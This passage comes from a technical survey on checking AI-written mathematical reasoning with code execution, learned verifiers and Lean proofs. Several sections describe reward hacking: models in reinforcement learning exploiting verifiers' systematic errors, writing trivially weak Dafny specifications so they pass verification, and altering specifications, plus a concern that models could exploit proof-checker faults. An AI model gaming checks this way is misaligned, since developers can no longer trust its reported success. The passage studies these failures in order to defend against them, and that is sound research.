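The results suggest that both explanations are partly true. Since execution added 5.4 points without an analysis, some errors must be easier to find by running the code, and the analysis seems to catch most of those too. But the analysis also catches many errors that code does not. The verifier trained only on analysis scored 9.2 points more than the one trained only on code, even when the code was run. Counting the errors by type, with and without execution, would show how much each explanation contributes.

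The 0.6-point gain may be partly chance. Execution added nothing on GSM8K, 0.6 points on MATH, 0.3 on OlympiadBench and 1.3 on Omni-MATH. The benchmark also consists of text solutions, in which the solver did the arithmetic without running code. When reasoning mixes text and Python, Python has usually done the main calculations already, so a verifier that runs code again would probably find even fewer arithmetic errors.

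GenPRM's lead over earlier verifiers does not isolate the effect of code. With a single sample, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2, compared with 73.5 for Zhang and colleagues' verifier of the same size. But the two had different base models and training data, and GenPRM writes far more text for each verdict.

### Symbolic checks in front of a learned verifier

GenPRM uses one model to check both calculations and reasoning. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between a symbolic program and a process reward model. Each step specifies an operation from a fixed library, its inputs, and a result with its unit. The program repeats the operation and rejects the step if the result or unit is wrong. The process reward model evaluates only the steps that pass.

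In their example, the problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules. A step that computes the momentum instead gets 2 × 3 = 6 kg·m/s. The calculation and unit are right for momentum, so the symbolic program passes the step. The process reward model has to detect that the step computes the wrong quantity.

To train the process reward model on errors that execution misses, Zi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 alter correct steps by proposing a different formula or swapping one input for another with the same unit, such as the initial velocity for the final one. A program then recalculated the result so that the altered step would pass the symbolic check.

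On ProcessBench, the process reward model scored 68.8 on its own and 74.2 with the symbolic check run first. This 5.4-point gain is much larger than the 0.6 points that execution added to the full GenPRM, probably because Zi and colleagues' model writes no analysis and its main training included no calculation errors, so it depends on the symbolic check to find them. The value of execution depends on what the learned verifier can already do. The combined score was only slightly above the 73.5 that Zhang and colleagues reached in January 2025 without any symbolic check.

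With the check, the process reward model had to score 28% fewer steps during a search for solutions, and the running time fell by 22%. The check could not judge 4.2% of steps in algebra and calculus, 26.1% on AIME 2024 and 38.5% in geometry, so the process reward model scored those steps instead.

Zi and colleagues also compared their system with ordinary Python on 100 MATH problems with more than four steps. Python ran flawed reasoning without raising an error in 21% of cases, compared with 5% for their system. The two differ in format, unit checks and the use of a learned verifier, so the comparison does not show which of these helped.

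Other work from 2026 uses symbolic tools to make training data. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes building wrong solutions with a known first error, so its location doesn't have to be inferred from continuations. Proof checkers such as Lean can also supply step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against the declared input and output types of its operation instead of using a learned verifier. This check needs no step labels, but types alone may not distinguish an initial velocity from a final one.

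*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes improving the step checks in a verifier's written reasoning without better step labels, by rewarding the verifier only for judging whole solutions correctly. The idea works when a wrong step leads to a wrong outcome. But if the outcome label comes from matching the final answer, training will reward the verifier for approving a flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

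Agreement between different models can also serve as a check, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can outperform process reward models. As with independently written programs, this agreement is weaker evidence when the models make the same mistake.

Labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares models on ProcessBench. A model trained on automatically generated step labels did very badly, and Zhang and colleagues' older verifier did best overall.

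Newer benchmarks such as PRMBench, from 2025, distinguish between kinds of error, with separate scores for simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. In Zi and colleagues' results, their combined system scored 58.0 for simplicity, which covers redundant and circular reasoning, compared with 73.0 for soundness and 77.3 for sensitivity. Running the solver's code can't detect circular reasoning either, so it could easily pass both kinds of verifier.

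### Comparing the two kinds of verifier

The table compares execution checks with learned verifiers that read the whole trajectory.

| | Execution checks | Learned verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Code and its output | Text, code, output and how they fit together |
| False accepts | Errors that leave the code running or the answer right | Plausible errors, especially on hard problems |
| False rejects | Missing imports, timeouts, wrong reference answers | Sound steps that are difficult or unusual |
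| Cost | Usually little processor time | One pass of a large model, or several long analyses |
| Repeatability | The same verdict each time for a deterministic program | A nearly fixed score, or analyses that vary between samples |
| New subjects | Python still runs, but special checks may not apply | Often less accurate |
| Stronger solvers | The rule stays the same, but the remaining errors may be subtler | A much weaker verifier can do harm |
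| Reference answers | Answer match needs them and a clean run does not | Training usually needs them, but use does not |

The compute required varies widely within each column. Zi and colleagues estimate that their symbolic check takes about 0.05 billion arithmetic operations per step and their process reward model takes 14.5 billion. GenPRM needs more because it writes an analysis and a program up to eight times for every step. Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of compute, but only when the developer prepares the training data. With eight continuations per step, a six-step solution needs 48.

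Learned verifiers can transfer to new subjects to some extent. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 234 questions from recent US exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The test scored only the chosen answers, so it did not measure whether the verifier could locate errors in chemistry or physics solutions. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that every verifier they tested did worse on the olympiad-level sets than on GSM8K and MATH combined.

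A verifier's usefulness also depends on the strength of the solver. Wang and colleagues found that a large reward model greatly improved selection among a small model's solutions. But when a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions, it did worse than majority voting. A developer who trains a stronger solver therefore has to test the verifier again. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes process reward models as vulnerable to differences between training and use, a weakness that a model can exploit during reinforcement learning.

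The main practical advantage of a trained verifier over answer match is that it can judge solutions to problems that have no reference answers, such as those Caco generates. Its training still depends on reference answers, since Monte Carlo labels come from them and the PRM800K labellers could see them. A wrong reference answer in the training data can therefore affect the verifier's verdicts on quite different problems.

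None of these studies applied both a clean-run check and a process reward model to the same interleaved trajectories and had people judge every step. Most of the evidence about learned verifiers comes from text solutions, while that about clean runs comes mostly from final answers. The comparison in the table is therefore partly inferred from how the two kinds of verifier work.

### A pipeline for building a dataset

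A developer can run the execution checks first and then apply the learned verifier to the trajectories that remain. Suppose the developer has 10,000 interleaved trajectories for olympiad-level problems with reference answers, and 4,000 reach the right answer. If 32% of those 4,000 contain a wrong step, as in the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the other 2,720 are sound.

The pipeline has four stages:

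1. Rerun all the code in a clean sandbox, keeping variables between calls. Reject a trajectory if its code fails and no later code repairs the failure. A stricter rule would discard too many right answers, as it would have in Bai and colleagues' test.
2. Compare the final answer with the reference answer.
3. Compare the text with the output mechanically. A script can reject a trajectory that reports a different number from the one Python printed. Where the programs are functions, the developer can also put them to a vote on new inputs, as in semantic parsing.
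4. Give the learned verifier the problem and the complete trajectory, including the real output. It looks for the first wrong step, and also checks whether the text reads the problem correctly, whether the code computes what the text describes, and whether the conclusion follows.

The example uses invented rates for the first and third stages. The first stage keeps 90% of trajectories with right answers and 75% of the others, and the third removes 20% of the flawed trajectories and 2% of the sound ones. The fourth stage uses the measured rates of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter verifier on OlympiadBench, which passed 85.5% of correct solutions and located the error in 48.4% of flawed solutions with right answers.

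| After this stage | Sound | Flawed, right answer | Wrong answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2,720 | 1,280 | 6,000 | 27% |
| Clean run | 2,448 | 1,152 | 4,500 | 30% |
| Answer match | 2,448 | 1,152 | 0 | 68% |
| Text and output comparison | 2,399 | 922 | 0 | 72% |
| Learned verifier | 2,051 | 476 | 0 | 81% |

Answer match does most of the filtering here, while the clean run raises precision by only three points. The order of the checks hardly affects which trajectories pass, because every check except the vote on new inputs evaluates each trajectory independently. But this order reduces the number of trajectories the learned verifier has to process from 10,000 to 3,321.

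The first three stages can reject every faulty coin solution except the one with the text "0 or 1 heads" above a correct program. Only the learned verifier can reject that one.

A better verifier would greatly improve precision. On OlympiadBench, o1-mini passed 95.6% of correct solutions and located 80.2% of errors. At those rates, the last stage would keep 2,293 sound trajectories and 183 flawed ones, for a precision of 93%. That figure may be too high, because the 80.2% includes errors in solutions with wrong answers, and the third stage would already have removed some of the easier cases.

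The developer can have some rejected trajectories revised instead of discarding them all. Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's criticisms to two solvers, and after three rounds of revision the solvers' average accuracy on four sets of problems had risen from 45.7% to 51.5%. Revised trajectories have to go through all the stages again. A small sample of the trajectories that failed answer match is also worth running through the learned verifier. If the verifier finds no fault in several solutions with the same answer, the reference answer may be wrong.

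Finally, people should read a random sample of the accepted trajectories, because the verifier's accuracy on ProcessBench may not carry over to trajectories with code. If 81% of a sample of 200 are sound, the margin of error is about five points. Reading a smaller sample of rejected trajectories is useful too, because precision would stay high even if the pipeline had rejected most of the sound geometry trajectories.

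## Execution results as a reward in reinforcement learning

When a developer filters a fixed set of trajectories, a flawed one that passes the check stays in the set. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to produce more of what the check accepts. If the check accepts some kind of wrong reasoning, the model may use it more often in each round, so even a small gap in the check can have a large effect.

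### The expected reward

Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 when the verifier accepts its trajectory and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance that the reasoning is sound, a the share of wrong reasoning that the verifier accepts, and b the share of sound reasoning that it rejects. Accepted sound reasoning contributes p(1 − b) to the expected reward and accepted wrong reasoning contributes (1 − p)a, so

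E[r] = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The reward grows by 1 − a − b as p goes from 0 to 1. This factor is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and negative for one that accepts wrong reasoning more often than sound reasoning.

In Bai and colleagues' test, all the code ran in 60.6% of correct responses and 36% of incorrect ones. Suppose a response earned a reward of 1 if all its code ran and 0 otherwise. At these rates, raising the share of correct responses from 20% to 60% would raise the expected reward only from 0.41 to 0.51, about a quarter as much. The rates are for correct and incorrect answers, so the effect of increasing the share of responses with sound reasoning may be different.

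The formula treats a and b as fixed, but training can change them. At these rates, a model that always reasoned soundly would receive an average reward of only 0.61, because its code would still fail in 39.4% of its solutions. A model whose code always ran would receive a reward of 1 even if it reasoned badly. Training can therefore increase the reward by making the code more reliable, which is useful, without improving the reasoning.

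The false accept rate of answer match can also change during training. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of several models' right answers. In a simulation of training, the share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. Suppose it is exactly 30% and answer match never rejects sound reasoning. When the model gets 40% of answers right, 28% of its solutions are sound and 12% are flawed but accepted, so a, the share of flawed solutions that are accepted, is 12/72, or 17%. When it gets 80% right, a is 24/44, or 55%. The factor, which is 1 − a here, falls from 0.83 to 0.45, so the reward tracks sound reasoning less closely as the model gets more answers right.

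### Random errors and systematic errors

Many of these systems train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several trajectories for each problem and gives each one an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes trajectories with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the average advantage of correct solutions exceeds that of wrong ones by

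(1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the expected reward. With p = 0.36, as in Bai and colleagues' test, the difference is 2.08 for a perfect verifier and 0.49 for the clean-run reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore doesn't restore the lost signal.

According to this theory, errors in the reward slow learning but don't stop it as long as 1 − a − b is positive. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the reward while training a small model to write Python, and learning reversed direction at zero, as predicted.

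The theory assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of acceptance, which is reasonable when the verifier's errors are random. If a verifier randomly gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a wrong solution sampled 100 times earns about 10 rewards and a sound one about 90, so training still favours the sound one. But if the verifier always accepts one particular wrong solution, that solution earns 100 rewards and training favours it instead. Execution checks are prone to this second kind of error because a deterministic check gives the same program the same verdict every time. For example, the solution that returned 1/2 because "the coin is fair" would earn the full reward on every attempt.

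Experiments with random errors mostly fit the theory. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python exercises with unit tests. They reversed every test result for a group of attempts with a set probability, redrawing the errors each time an exercise came up. The average test score was 89.0% without errors. It stayed within 1 point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, fell by 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Reversing a share e of the results makes both a and b equal to e, so the factor is 1 − 2e, which is 0.4 at 30% and 0 at 50%.

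The evaluation used only 90 exercises, and the loss at 20% could be as large as 3 points. How the errors are grouped may matter too. The best score was 86.4% when Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual attempts, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups, though this comparison rests on only a few runs.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes tests of systematic errors, in which the verifier accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. Training either levelled off below its normal result or collapsed, depending on the feature. For one feature that caused a collapse, the researchers also varied how often the verifier accepted such answers. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. This fits the count of rewards above,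 since a wrong solution that the verifier accepts half the time earns less than a sound one that it nearly always accepts.

Real verifiers make systematic errors too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training code-writing models, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The share of wrong solutions accepted may be much lower, but a model that finds an accepted one can earn the reward with it every time.

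A wrong reference answer also causes a systematic error. Answer match then rejects every sound solution to that problem, so b is 1 and the factor is −a. As in rStar-Math, this is harmful when some attempts reach that wrong answer, because training then pushes the model towards those attempts.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined an earlier study's finding that a model learned almost as well from entirely incorrect reference answers as from correct ones. They found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers were right. After they removed those right answers, training on the rest gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers, and did no better than rewarding only the format of the answer.

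The incorrect answers were the base model's own mistakes, so the model could easily produce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, even though its reasoning was worse. A rising reward therefore does not by itself show that training is working.

Using random numbers as reference answers did even more harm and left the model less accurate than before training. The formula predicts little learning in this case, because the model would rarely match a random number, but it doesn't predict harm. GRPO may magnify the effect of accidental matches, because a single match in a group of 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9.

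Human errors in training data can also make models less accurate. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

### Why most systems reward only the answer

Developers can also base the reward on whether the code runs without errors, in addition to whether the answer is correct. *ToRL* (2025) defines a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.5 if the response contains code that fails to run. A right answer with failed code still receives 0.5, which is more than any wrong answer receives.

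However, GRPO compares trajectories only within a group. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong and the code fails in eight of them. If only the answer counts, every attempt earns the same reward and the group has no effect on training. With the deduction, the rewards are −1 and −1.5, so the wrong solutions whose code ran get an advantage of +1, the same as right answers would get in a group that was half right. A smaller deduction wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the deduction's size. ToRL's default experiments leave the deduction out.

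Cheng and colleagues also reward only the answer. They argue that a reward for using tools is hard to weight and may lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. They encourage the use of Python by choosing problems that are hard to solve in text alone. Their 30-billion-parameter model, trained without a separate reward for running code, scored 99.2% on AIME 2025.

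Rewarding only the answer doesn't necessarily correct a model's poor use of Python. When Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an early version of their model that called Python often but ineffectively, training amplified this pattern and eventually collapsed.

Some developers reward models for writing code that runs. *Tool-R1* (2025) adds rewards for the share of code that parses and the share that runs. *CodeDance* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, penalizes each turn in which the code fails by 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that such rewards can help. With a weight of 0.1, an execution reward raised the best accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1% for one training method and from 38.3% to 41.0% for another. A weight of 0.5 made results worse, perhaps because it discouraged the model from experimenting with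 code.

Rewarding valid syntax alone is riskier. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that this reward kept models stable if they write one token at a time, but severely lowered every benchmark score of DiffuCoder, which generates code by diffusion instead.

### Selecting the cleanest correct trajectories

Shang and colleagues kept the answer-only reward in rStar2-Agent and used execution errors to decide which trajectories to train on. With ordinary GRPO, the share of failed tool calls in rewarded trajectories fell at first, then levelled off at 10% to 15%. Their method works as follows for each problem:

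1. The model writes 32 trajectories, twice as many as training will use.
2. Answer match gives each one a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The system keeps half of the wrong trajectories, chosen uniformly at random.
4. It also keeps half of the right ones, favouring those with few failed calls and a correct format.

If 12 trajectories are right and 20 are wrong, training uses 6 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A penalty lowers a right trajectory's chance of selection but doesn't change its reward. The penalty is 0.25 if one of four calls failed, and 0.5 if the trajectory has no calls, to encourage the model to use Python. Missing or repeated answer sections can add as much as 1 more.

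Code that runs without errors therefore can't give a wrong solution a positive advantage, as it could with ToRL's deduction. Sampling the wrong trajectories uniformly keeps varied mistakes for the model to learn from. Selection still doesn't check the text, so a false sentence beside working code does not increase the penalty.

To measure the effect of the selection, Shang and colleagues trained for 300 steps with and without it. With the selection, the model was more accurate on AIME 2024 and 2025 throughout training and wrote shorter responses. The share of failed calls in rewarded trajectories also kept falling.

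However, the version with selection sampled 32 trajectories per problem, while the version without it sampled only 16. A fairer comparison would have sampled 32 for both and discarded half at random in the version without selection. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of execution errors from that of format errors.

Shang and colleagues argue against penalising tool errors directly because a penalty needs careful tuning, may lead to reward hacking, and can discourage exploration early in training, when the model still reasons poorly. The ablation did not include a penalty, so it doesn't test these reasons. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, the gains from a weight of 0.1 suggest that a small execution reward can work, but the losses at 0.5 support the concern about tuning.

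They had a related failure of their own, in which accuracy fell after they made the selection less likely to keep correct trajectories with repeated text. They found it hard to tell useless repetition from sound reasoning. For example, a model may run nearly the same code on different inputs to check a result, and a simple test for repetition counts this as a fault.

### Repairing trajectories

*Guided by Trajectories* instead uses a language model to rewrite trajectories whose answer is wrong or whose quality score is too low. The score combines length, repetition and the absence of words that express doubt, such as "maybe" or "recheck". A rewritten trajectory must pass the same checks on its answer and score before it enters the training set.

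Repair can keep difficult problems in the data even when all the model's own attempts are poor, whereas selection needs at least some good ones. But the test doesn't check whether each step is true, so a fluent rewrite with the right answer and a false argument could pass.

The pairs of original and repaired trajectories also train a reward model, which is then part of the reward in reinforcement learning:

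| Trajectory | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 0 |
| Valid format, answer at least partly right | answer score + α × trajectory score |

The weight α controls how much the reward model counts, and negative trajectory scores count as 0. The trajectory score applies only when the answer is at least partly right, so a wrong solution gets no reward for being well written.

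*Guided by Trajectories* reports an average of 34.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for the best earlier method. In an ablation on four of these benchmarks, the full method scored 35.0%, compared with 29.0% without the trajectory reward. Most of this 6-point difference came from AIME 2024, where the full method solved seven of the 30 problems and the version without the reward solved one.

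The evidence for repair itself is weaker. The paper reports a significant drop when repair is removed from fine-tuning, but its table gives 28.84% with repair and 28.77% without.

### Learning from error messages

A model may be able to learn from trajectories with failed code. Shang and colleagues examined 64 trajectories to find where their trained model was least certain of its next word. These places often came just after the interpreter returned a result or an error, when the model was interpreting it.

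In one example, SymPy raised an error while the model was checking a division of polynomials. The model worked out the cause, wrote a simpler program and tested eight cases, and its final answer was correct. A rule that rejected every trajectory with a failed call would have discarded this one. Shang and colleagues' selection makes such trajectories less likely to enter training but doesn't exclude them. The quality score in *Guided by Trajectories* may discourage this behaviour more, since it penalises the word "recheck".

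Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, trained models to recover from errors. When a tool call fails during training, their system adds an error message to the conversation, has the model make several attempts to continue from there, and rewards the better ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the error recovery rate by 5.7 points and overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. The tools were services such as booking systems rather than Python, so the gain for mathematical reasoning could differ.

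Another option is to reward a call according to what happens afterwards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, start several continuations from the same point in a solution, some of which use Python. The advantage of a branch s is

A(s) = [r(s) − r(root)] + [r(s) − r(parent)]

where r is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If half of all continuations succeed, half succeed from the parent, and three quarters succeed after a Python call, the branch with the call has an advantage of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A call that fails but leads to a useful correction can therefore earn credit, and one that runs without helping earns none.

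The method scored 73.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 69.2% for reinforcement learning in text alone. But like Monte Carlo labels, it gives credit to a false step if that step makes the right answer easier to reach.

### Rules and learned verifiers as rewards

A rule-based program usually does the answer matching, and it can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Shang and colleagues found that existing programs could not reliably match (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) with the equivalent (a+c)(c+b)(b+a), so they trained only on problems with whole-number answers. This restriction makes the reward more reliable but excludes proofs and most problems whose answer is a formula.

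A learned verifier can recognise more forms of an answer than a rule can. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.2% agreement on 168 answers chosen to test verifiers. Using a strong model as the verifier during training mattered most when answers were hard to compare. A rule worked about as well for competition problems, whose answers were mostly numerical.

High accuracy on a fixed test doesn't make a learned verifier safe as a reward, because training pushes the model toward wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that learned verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers but more vulnerable to reward hacking, which raised the training reward without a matching improvement in the model. Rules rejected more correct answers, especially as the policy model got stronger. The paper recommends rules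 wherever they are accurate enough, and a combination of the two elsewhere. It also found that verifiers that only output a score were much more robust than those that wrote an analysis first.

Plesner and colleagues compared two learned verifiers that predicted whether code would pass its tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier gave a best score of 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached with real tests, while training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier gave only 70.4%. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Because there was only one run for each verifier, the comparison can't show which difference between them mattered.

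Learned rewards can still work better than rewarding answer matches if the verifier is good enough, as in Mang and colleagues' experiment. Their verifier was trained on scores from a much stronger model, which may have made it harder to exploit.

Developers can watch for reward hacking by regularly scoring the model with a check that isn't used in the reward. In Plesner and colleagues' run with the small verifier, the score on real tests peaked at step 39 and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the verifier kept rising.

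## What a proof checker adds to a Python run

Python returns dependable results but does not check arguments. A learned verifier can read an argument, but it makes errors that training may exploit. A proof checker can check an argument if someone has written it in a formal language. The best-known such language is Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls the most popular among mathematicians. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. Most users build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

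### Some cases and all cases

Take the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A Python program can test it for many values of n:

```python
print(all(sum(2*i + 1 for i in range(n)) == n**2 for n in range(1000)))
```

It prints `True`, which settles the claim for n from 0 to 999. A Lean proof settles it for every n:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
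  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement, and the rest is a proof by induction. The `zero` line proves the case n = 0. The last line assumes that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and adds the next one, 2n + 1. It then uses `ring`, an algebra command, to show that n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². For a false claim such as "n² + n + 41 is always prime", the Python test passes if it stops before n = 40, but no valid Lean proof exists.

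Lean therefore removes two of Python's limits, because it can cover infinitely many cases and it checks inferences as well as calculations. In the rStar-Math example, the argument for a false statement was written in comments, and Python only printed the conclusion. Lean would have required the argument as code and could not have accepted it as a proof. But Lean skips comments just as Python does, so an argument in comments beside a Lean proof is still unchecked.

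Lean would catch only some of the errors in the faulty coin solutions. It would reject "the coin is fair, so 1/2" and "three of six values, so 3/6", because neither inference follows from the definition of five tosses. It would accept a valid proof that the probability of at least 2 heads is 13/16, even though this answers the wrong question. It would also accept a correct proof accompanied by the mistaken text "We add the sequences with 0 or 1 heads." Any mechanical check that covers only the formal part would miss these two errors, because the first is a mismatch between the formal statement and the problem, and the second is a mismatch between the formal proof and the text.

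### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Length is no longer much of an obstacle to formal checking. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on the Lean community blog, certified the proof as correct.

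The certification covered four points:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. The community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
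4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The extra checkers guard against faults in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become good at finding such faults that year, and that people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen a model do this without being asked. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Checking can also be quick once the code has been compiled. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

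A finite check of the same hypothesis took about four times as many lines of code as the general proof, which covers every zero. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a Lean library that confirms the hypothesis only for zeros within 10⁸ of the real axis. The library has 66 million lines, excluding documentation and blank lines, and took more than 240,000 processor hours to build.

### Whether the statement is the right one

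Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result, but somebody has to read the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but "not whether it is the intended statement". For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's statement is short:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

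Even stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean took some care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains why the statement includes the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. As a result, Mathlib's zeta function has a value of about −0.977 at 1. If that value had been 0, a statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. David Loeffler's first version lacked the condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The final version predates the proof, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis.

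The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles in Lean but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers and n ≥ 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof.

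The formal statement may also be about something else. OpenAI published 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Reading the statement can take a lot of work too. For a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, it involves about 5,600 lines of definitions.

### Misreadings that leave no trace

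Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, put the limit in general terms. Their system keeps the solution in ordinary language but rewrites it as a sequence of states. Each state lists what the solution has established and what it still has to find. Every change between states needs a justification, which must be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The rule is

Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ)

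where Δ is the set of changes from one state to the next and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the evidence eᵢ justifies. Language models judge whether each step obeys the rule.

The format helps expose hidden assumptions, because an assumption has to appear as a change with no justification. In a test on proofs with planted errors, the step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while the same model caught 20 when it judged each proof as a whole. Each method caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors.

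Every change can be justified even when the problem has been misread. Suppose the first state for the coin problem misstates the question as the probability of at least 2 heads. The next states add that there are 32 sequences, that 26 of them have at least 2 heads, and that the probability is 26/32. Each of these changes has a good justification. Saldivar and Slivinski also give the example of confusing "at most" with "at least", and conclude that a verifier given only the record cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in it. They note that Lean has the same gap.

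Saldivar and Slivinski's partial remedy is a separate judge that compares the first state with the original problem. The judge could detect that "at most" has become "at least", but they acknowledge that it can miss subtler misreadings. None of the five kinds of planted error was a misreading, so the test does not show how well the judge detects them.

The full system accepted 105 of 185 expert-level answers, and 96 of those (91.4%) matched the answer key, compared with 83.8% of all 185. Models that gave each answer a confidence score did as well, with 97 and 98 correct among the 105 answers they scored highest. The state format is therefore more useful for showing where an argument depends on an assumption than for raising precision.

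### When training rewards weak statements

A model that writes its own formal statement can pass a proof checker by writing one that is easy to prove. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A specification has preconditions, which define the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postconditions for every allowed input.

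When Yan and colleagues rewarded models for valid syntax and acceptance by the verifier, the acceptance rate rose but the specifications got worse. The models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones. For example, "the result is at least the first number" is true of a program that returns the larger of two numbers and is easy to prove, but a program that always returns the first number also satisfies it.

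They therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. With P for preconditions and Q for postconditions, the verifier had to prove two implications:

P_ref ⇒ P_new

P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

The new specification must allow every input the reference allows, and for those inputs its guarantees must imply the reference's. In the example, "at least the first number" does not imply "the larger of the two", so that specification earns no extra reward.

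This reward stopped the decline in quality, but acceptance was not a reliable sign of a strong specification. On 300 difficult programs, the verifier accepted 14.0% of the specifications from the 14-billion-parameter model, but only 7.7% were shown to be at least as strong as the reference. The references came from Claude, so some may have been too weak.

A safer approach is to fix the specification in advance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave the model a specification and had it write the program and proof. Their reward gives partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeds. It subtracts 1 if the model alters the specification and 3 if it assumes something it was supposed to prove. A submission that passes the verifier by altering the specification therefore scores below any honest attempt. Training with this reward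 raised the success rate on held-out DafnyBench programs from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward.

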